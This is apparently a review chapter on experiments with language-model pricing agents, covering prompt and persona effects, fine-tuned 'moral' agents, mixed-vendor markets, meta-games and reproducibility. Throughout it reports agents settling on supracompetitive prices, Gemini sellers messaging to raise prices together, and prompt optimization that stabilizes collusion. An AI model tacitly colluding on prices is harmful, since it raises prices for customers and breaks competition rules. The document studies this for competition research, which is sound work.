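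Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, studied personality traits rather than pricing styles. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that agreeableness led to cooperation in all three models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. This result is hard to apply to pricing because an agreeable player in a prisoner's dilemma has one other party to please, whereas a seller has a rival who wants high prices and customers who want low ones.

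### Training a preference into the model

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether a described character leads to consistent choices, using a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when moving first, 98 percent in response to cooperation and 2 percent in response to defection. When the prompt described the agent as purely self-interested, these rates became 66, 100 and 34 percent. A self-interested second mover should never cooperate, so the persona, if anything, made the model less self-interested when it moved second.

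They therefore turned to fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples and so changes the model itself and not just its instructions. They wanted two kinds of agent. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff an agent expects from strategy $x$ when the other player uses $y$, and let $\hat y$ be what it believes the other will do. The rational agent maximizes $\pi(x,\hat y)$. The moral agent maximizes

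$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

with $\kappa$ = 0.5. The second term is what the agent would earn if the other player did as it does, a version of Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everybody to act.

For each agent, Lu and colleagues generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs, computed the best strategy under the agent's formula, and wrote out the calculation as a model answer. In one published example, mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The calculation assumes that the second mover cooperates 28 percent of the time if the first mover cooperates and 11 percent of the time if the first mover defects. A rational first mover therefore cooperates, for an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, compared with 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting. A rational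 second mover responds to cooperation by defecting, because 90 is more than 81. Under the moral formula, the second mover should cooperate too. If both players followed the rational strategy, each would get 34 when moving first and 90 when moving second, an average of 62 if they moved first equally often. Two players who cooperated in both roles would always get 81 each.

After training on examples that didn't involve prices, the rational agent never cooperated as second mover, and the moral agent returned cooperation 89 percent of the time.

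### What the trained agents charged

Lu and colleagues then placed the agents in the standard logit duopoly with P1 and P2. Each pairing played three runs of 300 periods per prompt, and the prices below are averages over the last 20 periods. (For the mixed pair, the paper gives the number of runs as three in one place and two in another.)

| Agent and rival | Price, P1 | Price index | Price, P2 | Price index |
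|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o, same | 1.838 | 0.81 | 1.528 | 0.12 |
| Rational, same | 1.726 | 0.56 | 1.475 | 0.00 |
| Moral, same | 1.639 | 0.37 | 1.436 | −0.08 |
| Rational, facing moral | 1.656 | 0.40 | 1.483 | 0.02 |
| Moral, facing rational | 1.683 | 0.47 | 1.490 | 0.04 |

In self-play, switching the prompt prefix from P2 to P1 raised the price by 0.31 for untrained GPT-4o, 0.25 for the rational agent and 0.20 for the moral one. The largest difference between agents under the same prompt was also 0.20. Changing a few sentences in the prefix therefore affected the price at least as much as training on 400 examples, though training made the agents less sensitive to the prefix.

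These results all come from three runs per cell, without standard errors. Prices in neighbouring periods are closely related, so averaging over 20 periods adds little information. The agents ranked in the same order under both prompts, but chance would produce that one time in six. The GPT-4o baseline is also uncertain, because when the consultancy Keystone ran GPT-4o in a market with the same parameters, in eight runs of 3,000 periods each, prices settled at the one-shot Nash level. Those runs were ten times as long, so some of the high prices at period 300 may still have been adjusting.

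There is also a problem with the word "moral". Lu and colleagues present the moral agent's price below the Nash level as consistent with Kantian preferences. But the other player in a duopoly is the rival seller, and customers are not players at all. A seller that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price is asking the cartel's question. With half the weight on that question, the one-shot pricing condition becomes

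$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-1.5s},$$

where $s$ is again one seller's share of the potential buyers. The factor 1.5 lies midway between the 1 of the Nash condition and the 2 of the joint-profit condition. The solution is about 1.71, well above the rational agent's one-shot price of 1.47. So in a single round the moral formula predicts higher prices than the rational one, and the agents in self-play did the opposite under both prompts. Two sellers at 1.436 also earn less than two sellers at the Nash price, so it is hardly a price that either would want both to charge. Perhaps the training strengthened some looser association between morality and fairness to customers, or perhaps three runs are too few to tell. Either way, a firm could not work out what such an agent would charge from the preferences it had been trained on.

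At the average P1 prices, the demand formula implies that the rational agent earns about 30.5 a period against a moral rival, while the moral agent earns about 28.6. Against a rational rival, they earn 31.1 and 28.5 respectively. On these numbers, a profit-seeking firm would choose the rational agent whichever agent its competitor used. It would need some other motive, such as fear of a cartel investigation, to choose the moral one.

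### English and Portuguese

Translating a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it is a useful check on persona effects. Neves and Bussmann ran this check at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*. Their market has two sellers, each with a unit cost of 2. A seller that charges $p$ when its rival charges $r$ sells 1400 − 200$p$ + 100$r$ units. The one-shot Nash price is 6 and the joint-profit price is 8. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played in both languages, and Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, played only in Portuguese. Each run lasted 400 rounds. The table gives the two sellers' median prices.

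| Condition | Gemini, English | Gemini, Portuguese | Sabiá-3, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.10 and 7.00 | 7.49 and 7.36 |
| Active persona | 7.30 and 7.30 | 8.30 and 8.30 | 7.01 and 8.90 |
| Active persona, sellers exchange messages | 6.79 and 6.82 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 7.02 and 7.21 |

Portuguese prompts raised the average price of the two Gemini sellers by 0.55 without a persona and by 1.00, half the distance between the benchmarks, with the active persona. When the sellers could exchange messages, Portuguese prompts lowered the average price by about 1.60. Neves and Bussmann write that Portuguese led to higher prices and profits in that condition too, and that prices were supracompetitive in every scenario, but their figures contradict both statements.

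The apparent effect of language changes sign when another feature of the experiment changes, so it is a poor basis for predicting anything about Brazilian shops. It may not be an effect of language. Neves and Bussmann report what they call representative runs, without saying how many runs they did. In the English run without a persona, two sellers with the same model and instructions had medians 0.60 apart, slightly more than the supposed effect of language in that condition. Neves and Bussmann estimate that a 400-round baseline run with Gemini costs about 18 cents, so fifty repetitions would have cost about nine dollars.

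The active persona raised Gemini's prices in both languages, by 0.80 in English and 1.25 in Portuguese. This consistency makes it somewhat better evidence, but higher prices need not mean better collusion. With the active persona, one Sabiá-3 seller had a median price of 8.90 against its rival's 7.01 and earned 2,208 a round. Its best reply, a price of about 6.25, would have earned roughly 3,600.

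The messages also matched the prices poorly. In round 17 of the English run, one Gemini seller proposed that both raise prices by 0.05 to 0.10, and the other agreed. A competition authority that read only the messages would have suspected a cartel, yet Gemini's median prices were lower with messages than without them in both languages.

### Artefacts of the prompt?

Changing a sentence in the prompt can raise or lower the agents' prices, so no single price level should be quoted for "language models". This is not a reason to dismiss the high prices as artefacts, because a deployed pricing agent also has a prompt, written by somebody at the firm or its software supplier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms, treats the prompt as one of the choices a firm makes when it hands a task to an agent. It interprets its results as behaviour under a particular prompting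 regime, not as a bias built into the model. On this reading, sensitivity to wording is a real property of pricing agents.

It matters whether the agents respond to what an owner means or to accidents of phrasing. If they respond to meaning, an instruction to compete hard should lower prices in any reasonable wording, and a regulator could learn something by reading it. P1 led to higher prices than P2 with GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and both fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. But these experiments all used the same two texts, so they show that the effect holds across models but not whether it would hold if the prompts were paraphrased. The study of food-additive names had the same weakness until other researchers tried fifty new names. In the Brazilian experiment, a translation meant to preserve the meaning changed prices about as much as a new persona did.

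### Which prompts do firms write?

Even if agents respond to meaning, predicting prices in real markets requires knowing how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose $p_{kl}$ is the average price in markets where one seller uses prompt $k$ and the other uses prompt $l$, and $w_{kl}$ is the share of such markets. The average price across all markets is then

$$\bar p=\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\,p_{kl}.$$

Experiments estimate the prices $p_{kl}$, usually only for sellers with identical prompts, but cannot estimate the shares. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found average prices above the one-shot Nash level in 76 percent of P1 runs and 29 percent of P2 runs. If a tenth of markets resembled the P1 runs and the rest the P2 runs, about 34 percent would have supracompetitive prices. If the proportions were reversed, about 71 percent would.

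Researchers choose pairs of prompts that differ in an interesting way, and polish both. The prompts firms write would probably differ from these in more than tone. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, expect firms to use operational phrases such as "optimize inventory" or "maximize revenue". This is an informed guess by software engineers at Walmart Global Tech and PayPal, writing in a personal capacity, and is not based on a sample of prompts. If they are right, some prompts would change the agent's goal. Agents that took "maximize revenue" literally would ignore their costs, and the one-shot Nash price in the standard logit duopoly would fall to about 0.50, half the cost of a unit. A sensible model might well not take the phrase literally, but experiments with P1 and P2 cannot show whether it would.

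Managers also put their own opinions into prompts, such as a price they have in mind or a theory about a competitor. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) designed an experiment to measure how far Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini favour such opinions when they recommend a price. Others might add an instruction not to collude, which lowered prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

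Many firms may write very little of the prompt themselves. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes ready-made designs from AI vendors, in which an agent connected to a merchant's inventory and pricing systems prepares price changes for a person to approve. Firms that use the same design would share most of their instructions, so rivals' prompts would be more alike than prompts drawn at random. Bichler and colleagues also find that prices depend on the form in which the agent receives its data, as well as on the prompt and model. A study that samples prompts would therefore have to sample the software that supplies the data too.

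Researchers could collect such a sample without access to company secrets by describing the market to people who set prices for a living and asking them to write the agent's instructions. They could then pair these prompts at random and report how much prices vary between prompts as well as between runs. They should also let participants revise their instructions after seeing the profits, since firms would.

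An experiment with an older kind of algorithm suggests how much the owners' choices could matter. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) offered human participants a self-learning pricing program capable of collusion. In one treatment, participants could hand over pricing at the start of each repeated game. In another, they received recommendations they could override. Prices in both treatments were lower than when participants set every price themselves.

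## Markets in which each seller runs a different language model

Competing firms may use pricing agents that run on models from different vendors. Nearly all the experiments so far had copies of the same model compete, so they are a poor guide to such markets. It isn't clear whether mixing models should raise or lower prices. Agents that share a decision rule can predict each other more easily, which should help them collude. But a model that strongly tends to price high might raise the prices of rivals that would have charged less among themselves.

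### Four providers, eleven markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests markets that mix models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee uses the cheapest model from each provider, with reasoning (the text a model generates for itself before it answers) set to the lowest available level. The market is the standard logit game with four sellers, in which the one-shot Nash price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05. The prompt is a shortened version of P1. Each agent receives the history of the last 20 periods and its own latest plan and insight, each at most 40 words long.

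Four of the markets contain a single model, six contain two sellers each of two models, and one contains all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods, and Lee scored the last 50. A run counts as settled if prices moved in no more than five of those 50 periods. The self-play results were:

| Model | Reasoning | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
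| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | off | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5-nano | minimal | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5-nano has the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers buy nothing. The agents' plans contain only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, with no profit calculation, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. The DeepSeek average is also misleading, because half of its runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

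Gemini's average includes four runs that stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opens. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. With 100 potential buyers, each seller earned 3.4 a period, less than half the Nash profit of 8.15. Any one seller could have earned about 54 by cutting its price to 1.79, or 17.8 if all the others had matched the cut at once. A sensible cartel would not stay at 3.00, so these four runs are stable pricing errors.

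### What happens when models mix

If mixing had no effect of its own, a market with two models should have a profit index midway between their self-play results. Lee compared each mixed market with that average:

| Market | Average of self-play results | Mixed market | Difference | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 | 14 of 20 |
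| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.36 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 5 of 20 |

The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the self-play markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without the GPT markets, the order reverses, with the three remaining mixed pairs averaging 0.66 and the three models in self-play 0.58. So mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion, and the outcome depends on which models are in the market.

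Lee's explanation centers on the first 30 periods. In every run, Gemini opens at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the joint-profit price. The sellers then lower their prices. During this phase, when a rival newly undercuts them, Gemini cuts its price about half the time and DeepSeek almost two thirds of the time. After period 30, Gemini changes its price in only 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent, and the market tends to stay at whatever price level it has reached. A market with two Gemini sellers starts at a higher price and settles at a higher price, and the other sellers' prices settle there too. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 alongside Gemini.

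This explanation fits the price paths, but Lee came up with it after seeing the results. A direct test would be to force Gemini to open at 2.00 and check whether the market still ends high. The opening price cannot be the full explanation, since DeepSeek opens higher than Claude, at 2.74 on average, but ends far below it.

The differences for individual markets are also uncertain. Lee's main test compares each mixed market with the corresponding markets where every seller runs the same model, and none of the seven differences remains significant after correction for the seven tests. The difference for Gemini and GPT went from −0.30 on the first day of data collection to +0.43 on the second. The difference for the four-model market was more consistent (−0.39 and −0.37), and in a second test it remains significant after correction.

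The four-model market comes closest to one in which every firm has its own vendor, and its average price was 1.41, not far above the Nash price. That low price may come from the variety of models or from the GPT-5-nano seller alone. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Lee ran no market with one seller each of the other three models, so the result doesn't establish that variety protects buyers.

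### The seller that keeps prices high earns less

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Buyers are sensitive to price here, so the six-cent discount raises a DeepSeek seller's score in the demand formula by 27 percent while reducing its margin by only 7 percent. At those average prices, a DeepSeek seller would earn 19.7 a period and a Gemini seller 16.7. Averaged over the runs, the profit index was 0.87 for DeepSeek and 0.59 for Gemini.

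Any seller slightly below a high price gains in this way. The gap lasted for 150 periods, which is more surprising. Once the market had settled, a Gemini seller newly undercut by a rival lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Lee likens this to price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price while others charge a little less and take the sales.

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the four-model market, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek there (0.16 to 0.12), so it is uncertain which of the two ranks first. The lower-priced seller also earned more when Fish and colleagues paired P1 with P2.

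This is hard to call collusion in the strict sense, because the leader seldom responds to an undercut. The followers also hold back from larger cuts. A DeepSeek seller maximizing only its current-period profit would have charged about 1.51 and earned 25.8. The actual seller may have predicted that a large cut would provoke a response even though a small one did not. Lee counts any undercut of a cent or more, and a seller that does not respond to a one-cent cut might still respond to a thirty-cent cut. Alternatively, the agents may have stopped experimenting. A forced price cut, like the one Tran and Yu used, would help distinguish between these explanations.

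### Cheap models and earlier models

Lee chose models by cost rather than by Fish and colleagues' test of how well a model sets prices as the sole seller. The freeze at 3.00 and GPT's drift both look like failures that test might have caught. A larger model, or the same model with reasoning switched on, might well detect that it is selling almost nothing. Lee's ranking therefore applies to four cheap models with minimal reasoning, under one prompt, in September 2026, and Lee expects it to go out of date within months.

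Cheap models are relevant to real deployments. Claude, the most expensive of the four, generated about 112 tokens (word fragments) per decision, at a cost of about 0.06 cents. A shop with fifty products has little reason to economize on that, but a retailer that reprices a million products every hour does. Differences in model size do not necessarily break up collusion. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired a large model with a small one, the large one anchored the price and the small one followed.

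In an earlier comparison of larger models, *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) ran three models in the standard duopoly between December 2024 and March 2025, each against itself, for 21 runs of 300 periods. Their collusion score is the price index over the last 50 periods, with each run capped between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scored 0.71, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42. When each model priced alone in three runs, GPT-4o and Claude found the best price every time and Gemini found it twice. The statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and Claude is therefore the reliable one.

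OpenAI's model was the most collusive of the three in early 2025, but in Lee's self-play markets OpenAI's model made the least profit and Anthropic's made the most. The two studies differ in model version, size, prompt and number of sellers, so they don't show why the result reversed. Given the reversal, a competition authority could not use the vendor's name as a warning sign of collusion.

Part of the reversal comes from how collusion is measured. On a capped price index, a run with absurdly high prices counts as perfect collusion. Lee's GPT markets would have scored at least 0.70 on this index, because prices averaged more than 2.35 in 14 of the 20 runs.

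The same team measured patience by asking each model to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. The implied yearly interest rates were 7.0 percent for GPT-4o, 8.0 for Gemini and 11.9 for Claude, so the more patient models were also the more collusive. Fish and colleagues note that this fits economic theory, but that three models give little statistical power. But if a period is a day, even Claude's rate means valuing tomorrow's profit at 99.97 percent of today's, while collusion in this duopoly requires only 39 percent. All three models are far more patient than collusion requires, so the theory does not explain why their prices would differ.

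The propensity to collude depends on the prompt as well as the model, so Lee's description of it as a fixed characteristic of the model seems too strong. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, switching between prompts P1 and P2 moved GPT-4o's price index by more than the spread between the three models in *EconEvals*.

### Would a firm keep the leader?

If a firm's agent earns less than its rivals' agents, whether to replace it depends on what the replacement would earn. Lee's figures give a rough estimate. The table shows the profit index of two sellers that use the model on the left when the other two use the model at the top.

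| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

When the two rivals use DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers keep the price up and earn 0.59, less than the DeepSeek sellers. If the Gemini sellers also switched to DeepSeek, no seller would keep the price up, and they would earn 0.24. Gemini is the best choice against every model except Gemini itself, against which Claude does better.

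This calculation assumes that two sellers switch at once, as might happen if both belong to one chain or buy from one vendor. If only one switches, one Gemini seller remains, and Lee did not run a market with three sellers of one model and one of another. If the remaining leader kept the price high alone, the firm that switched would do better as a follower. Each Gemini seller would then prefer that the other lead, and the high price might not last.

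Instead of replacing the model, a firm could tell its agent to match the lowest price in the market. If one Gemini seller at 1.85 did so and no other seller reacted, its profit would rise from 16.7 to 18.7. The rule would also stop that seller from leading on price. Whether a firm changes its agent depends largely on how its managers judge it. They may be content if they compare profit with last year's, but if they watch market share, they will see rivals selling about a quarter more.

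### The choice of agent as a game

The table above is a small example of a meta-game, a game in which firms choose pricing agents and the agents then play the market. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* studies such games systematically. For language models, the method has four steps:

1. Build a menu of strategies. Each combines a model, a hint in the prompt and a history of earlier play for the agent to read. The hints are to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it, to earn well even against a rival that does this, or nothing. The history is empty or comes from play against the same model, a Q-learning program that colludes robustly, or a tit-for-tat player, which copies its opponent's last move.
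2. Let the strategies play each other in pairs in the logit duopoly.
3. Enter the average profits in a table.
4. Look for equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither firm would earn more by choosing something else from the menu.

The menu had 24 strategies across two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price regardless of its opponent, so the main analysis uses six strategies with GPT-5-mini. These strategies played 50 rounds, with 40 repetitions.

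Only two of the six appear in any equilibrium, and both collude. One was given a history of play against tit-for-tat and the hint to predict its rival. The other was given a history of play against the Q-learning program and no hint. Against themselves and each other, they earned 0.29 to 0.31 per potential buyer, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under perfect collusion. That is a profit index of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, so the paper is generous in describing their profits as close to perfect collusion.

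The agent with the plain prompt and no history priced competitively unless the game began at a collusive price. An experimenter who had tested only that agent in self-play would have reported little collusion. Yet firms choosing among all the agents, each in its own interest, could settle on ones that collude.

Firms in an equilibrium have no incentive to leave it, but they may never reach it. If the rival keeps the plain prompt, every available strategy earns about 0.23 or less, so neither firm gains much by being the first to switch. To limit costs, the researchers allowed only four prices, at about 1.25, 1.47, 1.70 and 1.92. The smallest possible undercut from the joint-profit price is therefore 22 cents, which rules out the six-cent discount that worked so well for DeepSeek in Lee's market. The equilibrium was found among only six strategies, and it might disappear if a firm could also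 choose to price just below its rival.

### How selection changes the prediction

An experiment with fixed agents covers only the second stage of this game. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explicitly limits itself to firms that have already committed to learning algorithms, and treats its result as an input to the first-stage question of which algorithm firms would choose. It summarizes an argument by Den Boer and co-authors, who doubt that Q-learning would survive the first stage because rational firms would choose an algorithm that exploits it while it learns.

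When sellers choose their own agents, their choices determine how common each pairing is and can raise or lower average prices. Choice made collusion possible with language models where the plain agent competed, but had the opposite effect with Q-learning and unequal costs. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit index of about 0.76 between programs with identical settings when one seller's costs were twice the other's. When *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* let sellers with costs of 1 and 0.8 choose their strategies, the low-cost seller mostly chose programs that price competitively, and collusion did not last. A result from fixed agents therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the prices firms would end up with.

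Researchers disagree about whether independent choices can lead to collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* argues that learning programs collude only if their designers set matching parameters, and that achieving the match amounts to explicit collusion between the designers. The meta-game results count against the general claim. The meta-game excluded pairs of programs that had trained together, and Q-learning strategies with equal costs still had collusive equilibria, with profit indices of about 0.5 to 0.7. Even if collusion requires matching parameters, two firms using language models can end up with matching agents by buying the same product.

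Vendors may do some of the selecting themselves. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model revise a prompt over three rounds, using the complete records of simulated duopolies. Total profit barely changed, but prices became steadier and the two sellers' profits moved closer to what each would earn under full collusion. The revised prompts included advice to keep relative discounts stable. Both sellers always received the same prompt, so the optimization did not favour one at the other's expense. This resembles a software supplier tuning one product on all its customers' results. If two competitors each tuned their own prompt, they would select for prompts that took sales from the other, and might well arrive at the six-cent discount instead.

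## Repeating an experiment when the model changes and outputs are random

AI companies replace their models so often that a pricing experiment can be out of date before publication. Fish and colleagues therefore reran part of their GPT-4 experiment in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices were again well above the competitive level. How much this adds to the evidence depends on what else changed between the two experiments and how much the results of either would vary if it were repeated exactly.

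### The GPT-5.2 rerun

The rerun used the same two-seller market and P1, the prompt prefix that had led to the higher prices with GPT-4. There were again 21 runs of 300 periods, always in self-play. Fish and colleagues averaged the last 50 periods:

| | Mean | Index | Median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.79 | 0.71 | 1.72 | 0.56 |
| Profit per seller | 27.19 | 0.43 | 29.19 | 0.60 |

They describe both price and profit as about halfway between the one-shot Nash level and the joint-profit level. That is a fair summary of the medians, but the mean price is 71 percent of the way up and the mean profit is 43 percent of the way up.

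This is odd because the profit index is normally higher than the price index when prices are between the two benchmarks. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period of every run, each would have earned 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between runs, between the two sellers or from one period to the next.

Suppose a third of the runs settled at 1.50, a third at 1.72 and a third at 2.15. The average price would be 1.79, but the average profit would be only 28.2. Unequal prices within a market have a similar effect. If one seller charges 1.60 and the other 1.98, the average price is again 1.79 and the average profit is 28.7, because most buyers go to the seller with the smaller margin. In the actual results, the mean price is above the median and the mean profit is below it, so a few runs with very high prices and poor profits probably explain part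 of the gap. Fish and colleagues do not report the spread across runs, which would show whether they do.

The GPT-5.2 results are also still supracompetitive, but they differ from the GPT-4 results. Under P1, GPT-4 sellers earned close to the most they could earn together. GPT-5.2 sellers earned less on average than GPT-4 sellers had earned even under P2 (27.2 against 28.6), although they charged more (1.79 against 1.69). The median profit was higher for GPT-5.2 (29.2 against 28.4), so a few bad runs may again explain its lower average. Fish and colleagues had checked that GPT-4 could find the best price as the only seller, but they describe no such check for GPT-5.2, so some of its high prices may simply be mistakes.

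### What changed besides the model

A request to a language model usually has a system message, which sets out the model's role, and a user message, which contains the material to respond to. In the main GPT-4 runs, Fish and colleagues put everything in the user message. For the rerun, they moved the prompt prefix to the system message. Models generally learn to give system messages more weight, so the move could have strengthened the effect of P1's wording.

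In their rerun with GPT-5.2, Fish and colleagues also set the reasoning effort to "high", a setting that GPT-4 did not have. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, users cannot set the temperature at that level. Temperature controls how random the output is, and Fish and colleagues had set it to 1 for GPT-4. It is unclear whether the agent's memory changed too. A footnote refers readers to the rerun for results with a newer "memory architecture", but the account of the rerun doesn't describe one.

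The rerun differs in so many ways that it tests whether the finding generalizes rather than repeating the experiment exactly. High prices under P1 persisted despite all these changes, so they are harder to dismiss as a quirk of one model from 2023. Low prices would have been difficult to interpret because any of the changes could have caused them. For the same reason, nobody can tell which change made the sellers less profitable.

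The rerun also left out P2, so it did not retest the effect of the prompt. A lawyer advising a firm on how to instruct its agent would care more about that effect than about the price level. Adding P2 would have been fairly cheap. A run takes 600 calls to the model, and if each call has 5,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output, a run costs about $30 at OpenAI's list prices and 21 runs cost about $640.

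### Sampling and rounding

Even with everything held fixed, two runs would differ. A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. (The formula has the same form as logit demand, with $T$ in the place of $\mu$.) Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores are 1 apart. At temperature 1, the software picks the likelier token 73 percent of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0, it always does.

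Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a run repeatable on an ordinary server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One customer's output therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

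To measure how much a model's output varies at temperature 0, an AI developer asked an open model from the Qwen family to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

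A pricing agent writes its thoughts, plans and insights in every period, so two agents produce 600 such texts over 300 periods. Many of the differences in wording between repeated runs would be harmless. But the plans and insights become part of the next prompt, so a small change of wording in one period can lead to a different price in a later one.

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts generated with it were identical. The software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a set of requests in a test with a smaller model. Only someone who controls the server can make this change, so it doesn't help a researcher who sends requests to OpenAI or Google.

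### Changes behind a model name

Companies also change a model, or how they run it, without renaming it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten companies serve models, and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the previous day's and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal range.

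They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but could not confirm them. Of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a study that collects data for two months has about a 13 percent chance that its model changes partway through.

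None of the 37 flagged changes occurred at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring for the GPT experiments. Those endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years, so finding no changes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year. The company that serves the model also matters, since the researchers flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

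Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that changed replies from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

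The misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. In a pricing experiment, a bug like this could affect an entire run but not the next, and the effect would look like ordinary variation between runs.

Unannounced model changes matter most when researchers compare runs from different dates. Fish and colleagues collected their P2 runs in December 2023 and January 2024, but their P3 runs, in which the agent was told to prefer early profit, date from March and April 2025. If OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4 in between, the comparison mixes the effect of that change with the effect of the prompt. Average prices were nearly identical, so a large distortion is unlikely, though the two effects could have cancelled out. Researchers can avoid this problem without extra runs by alternating P2 and P3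 runs, so that any change affects both about equally.

### Withdrawn models

The original experiment used one model snapshot (a fixed, dated version), gpt-4-0613. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut this snapshot down on October 23, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements. By November 18, OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns, so it has evidently shut the snapshot down. Nobody can run the original experiment again unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity, which it may do for some developers after a shutdown.

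Nobody tried a forced price cut on the GPT-4 agents, and that test can no longer be run. The published data cannot replace it, because the test requires running the model.

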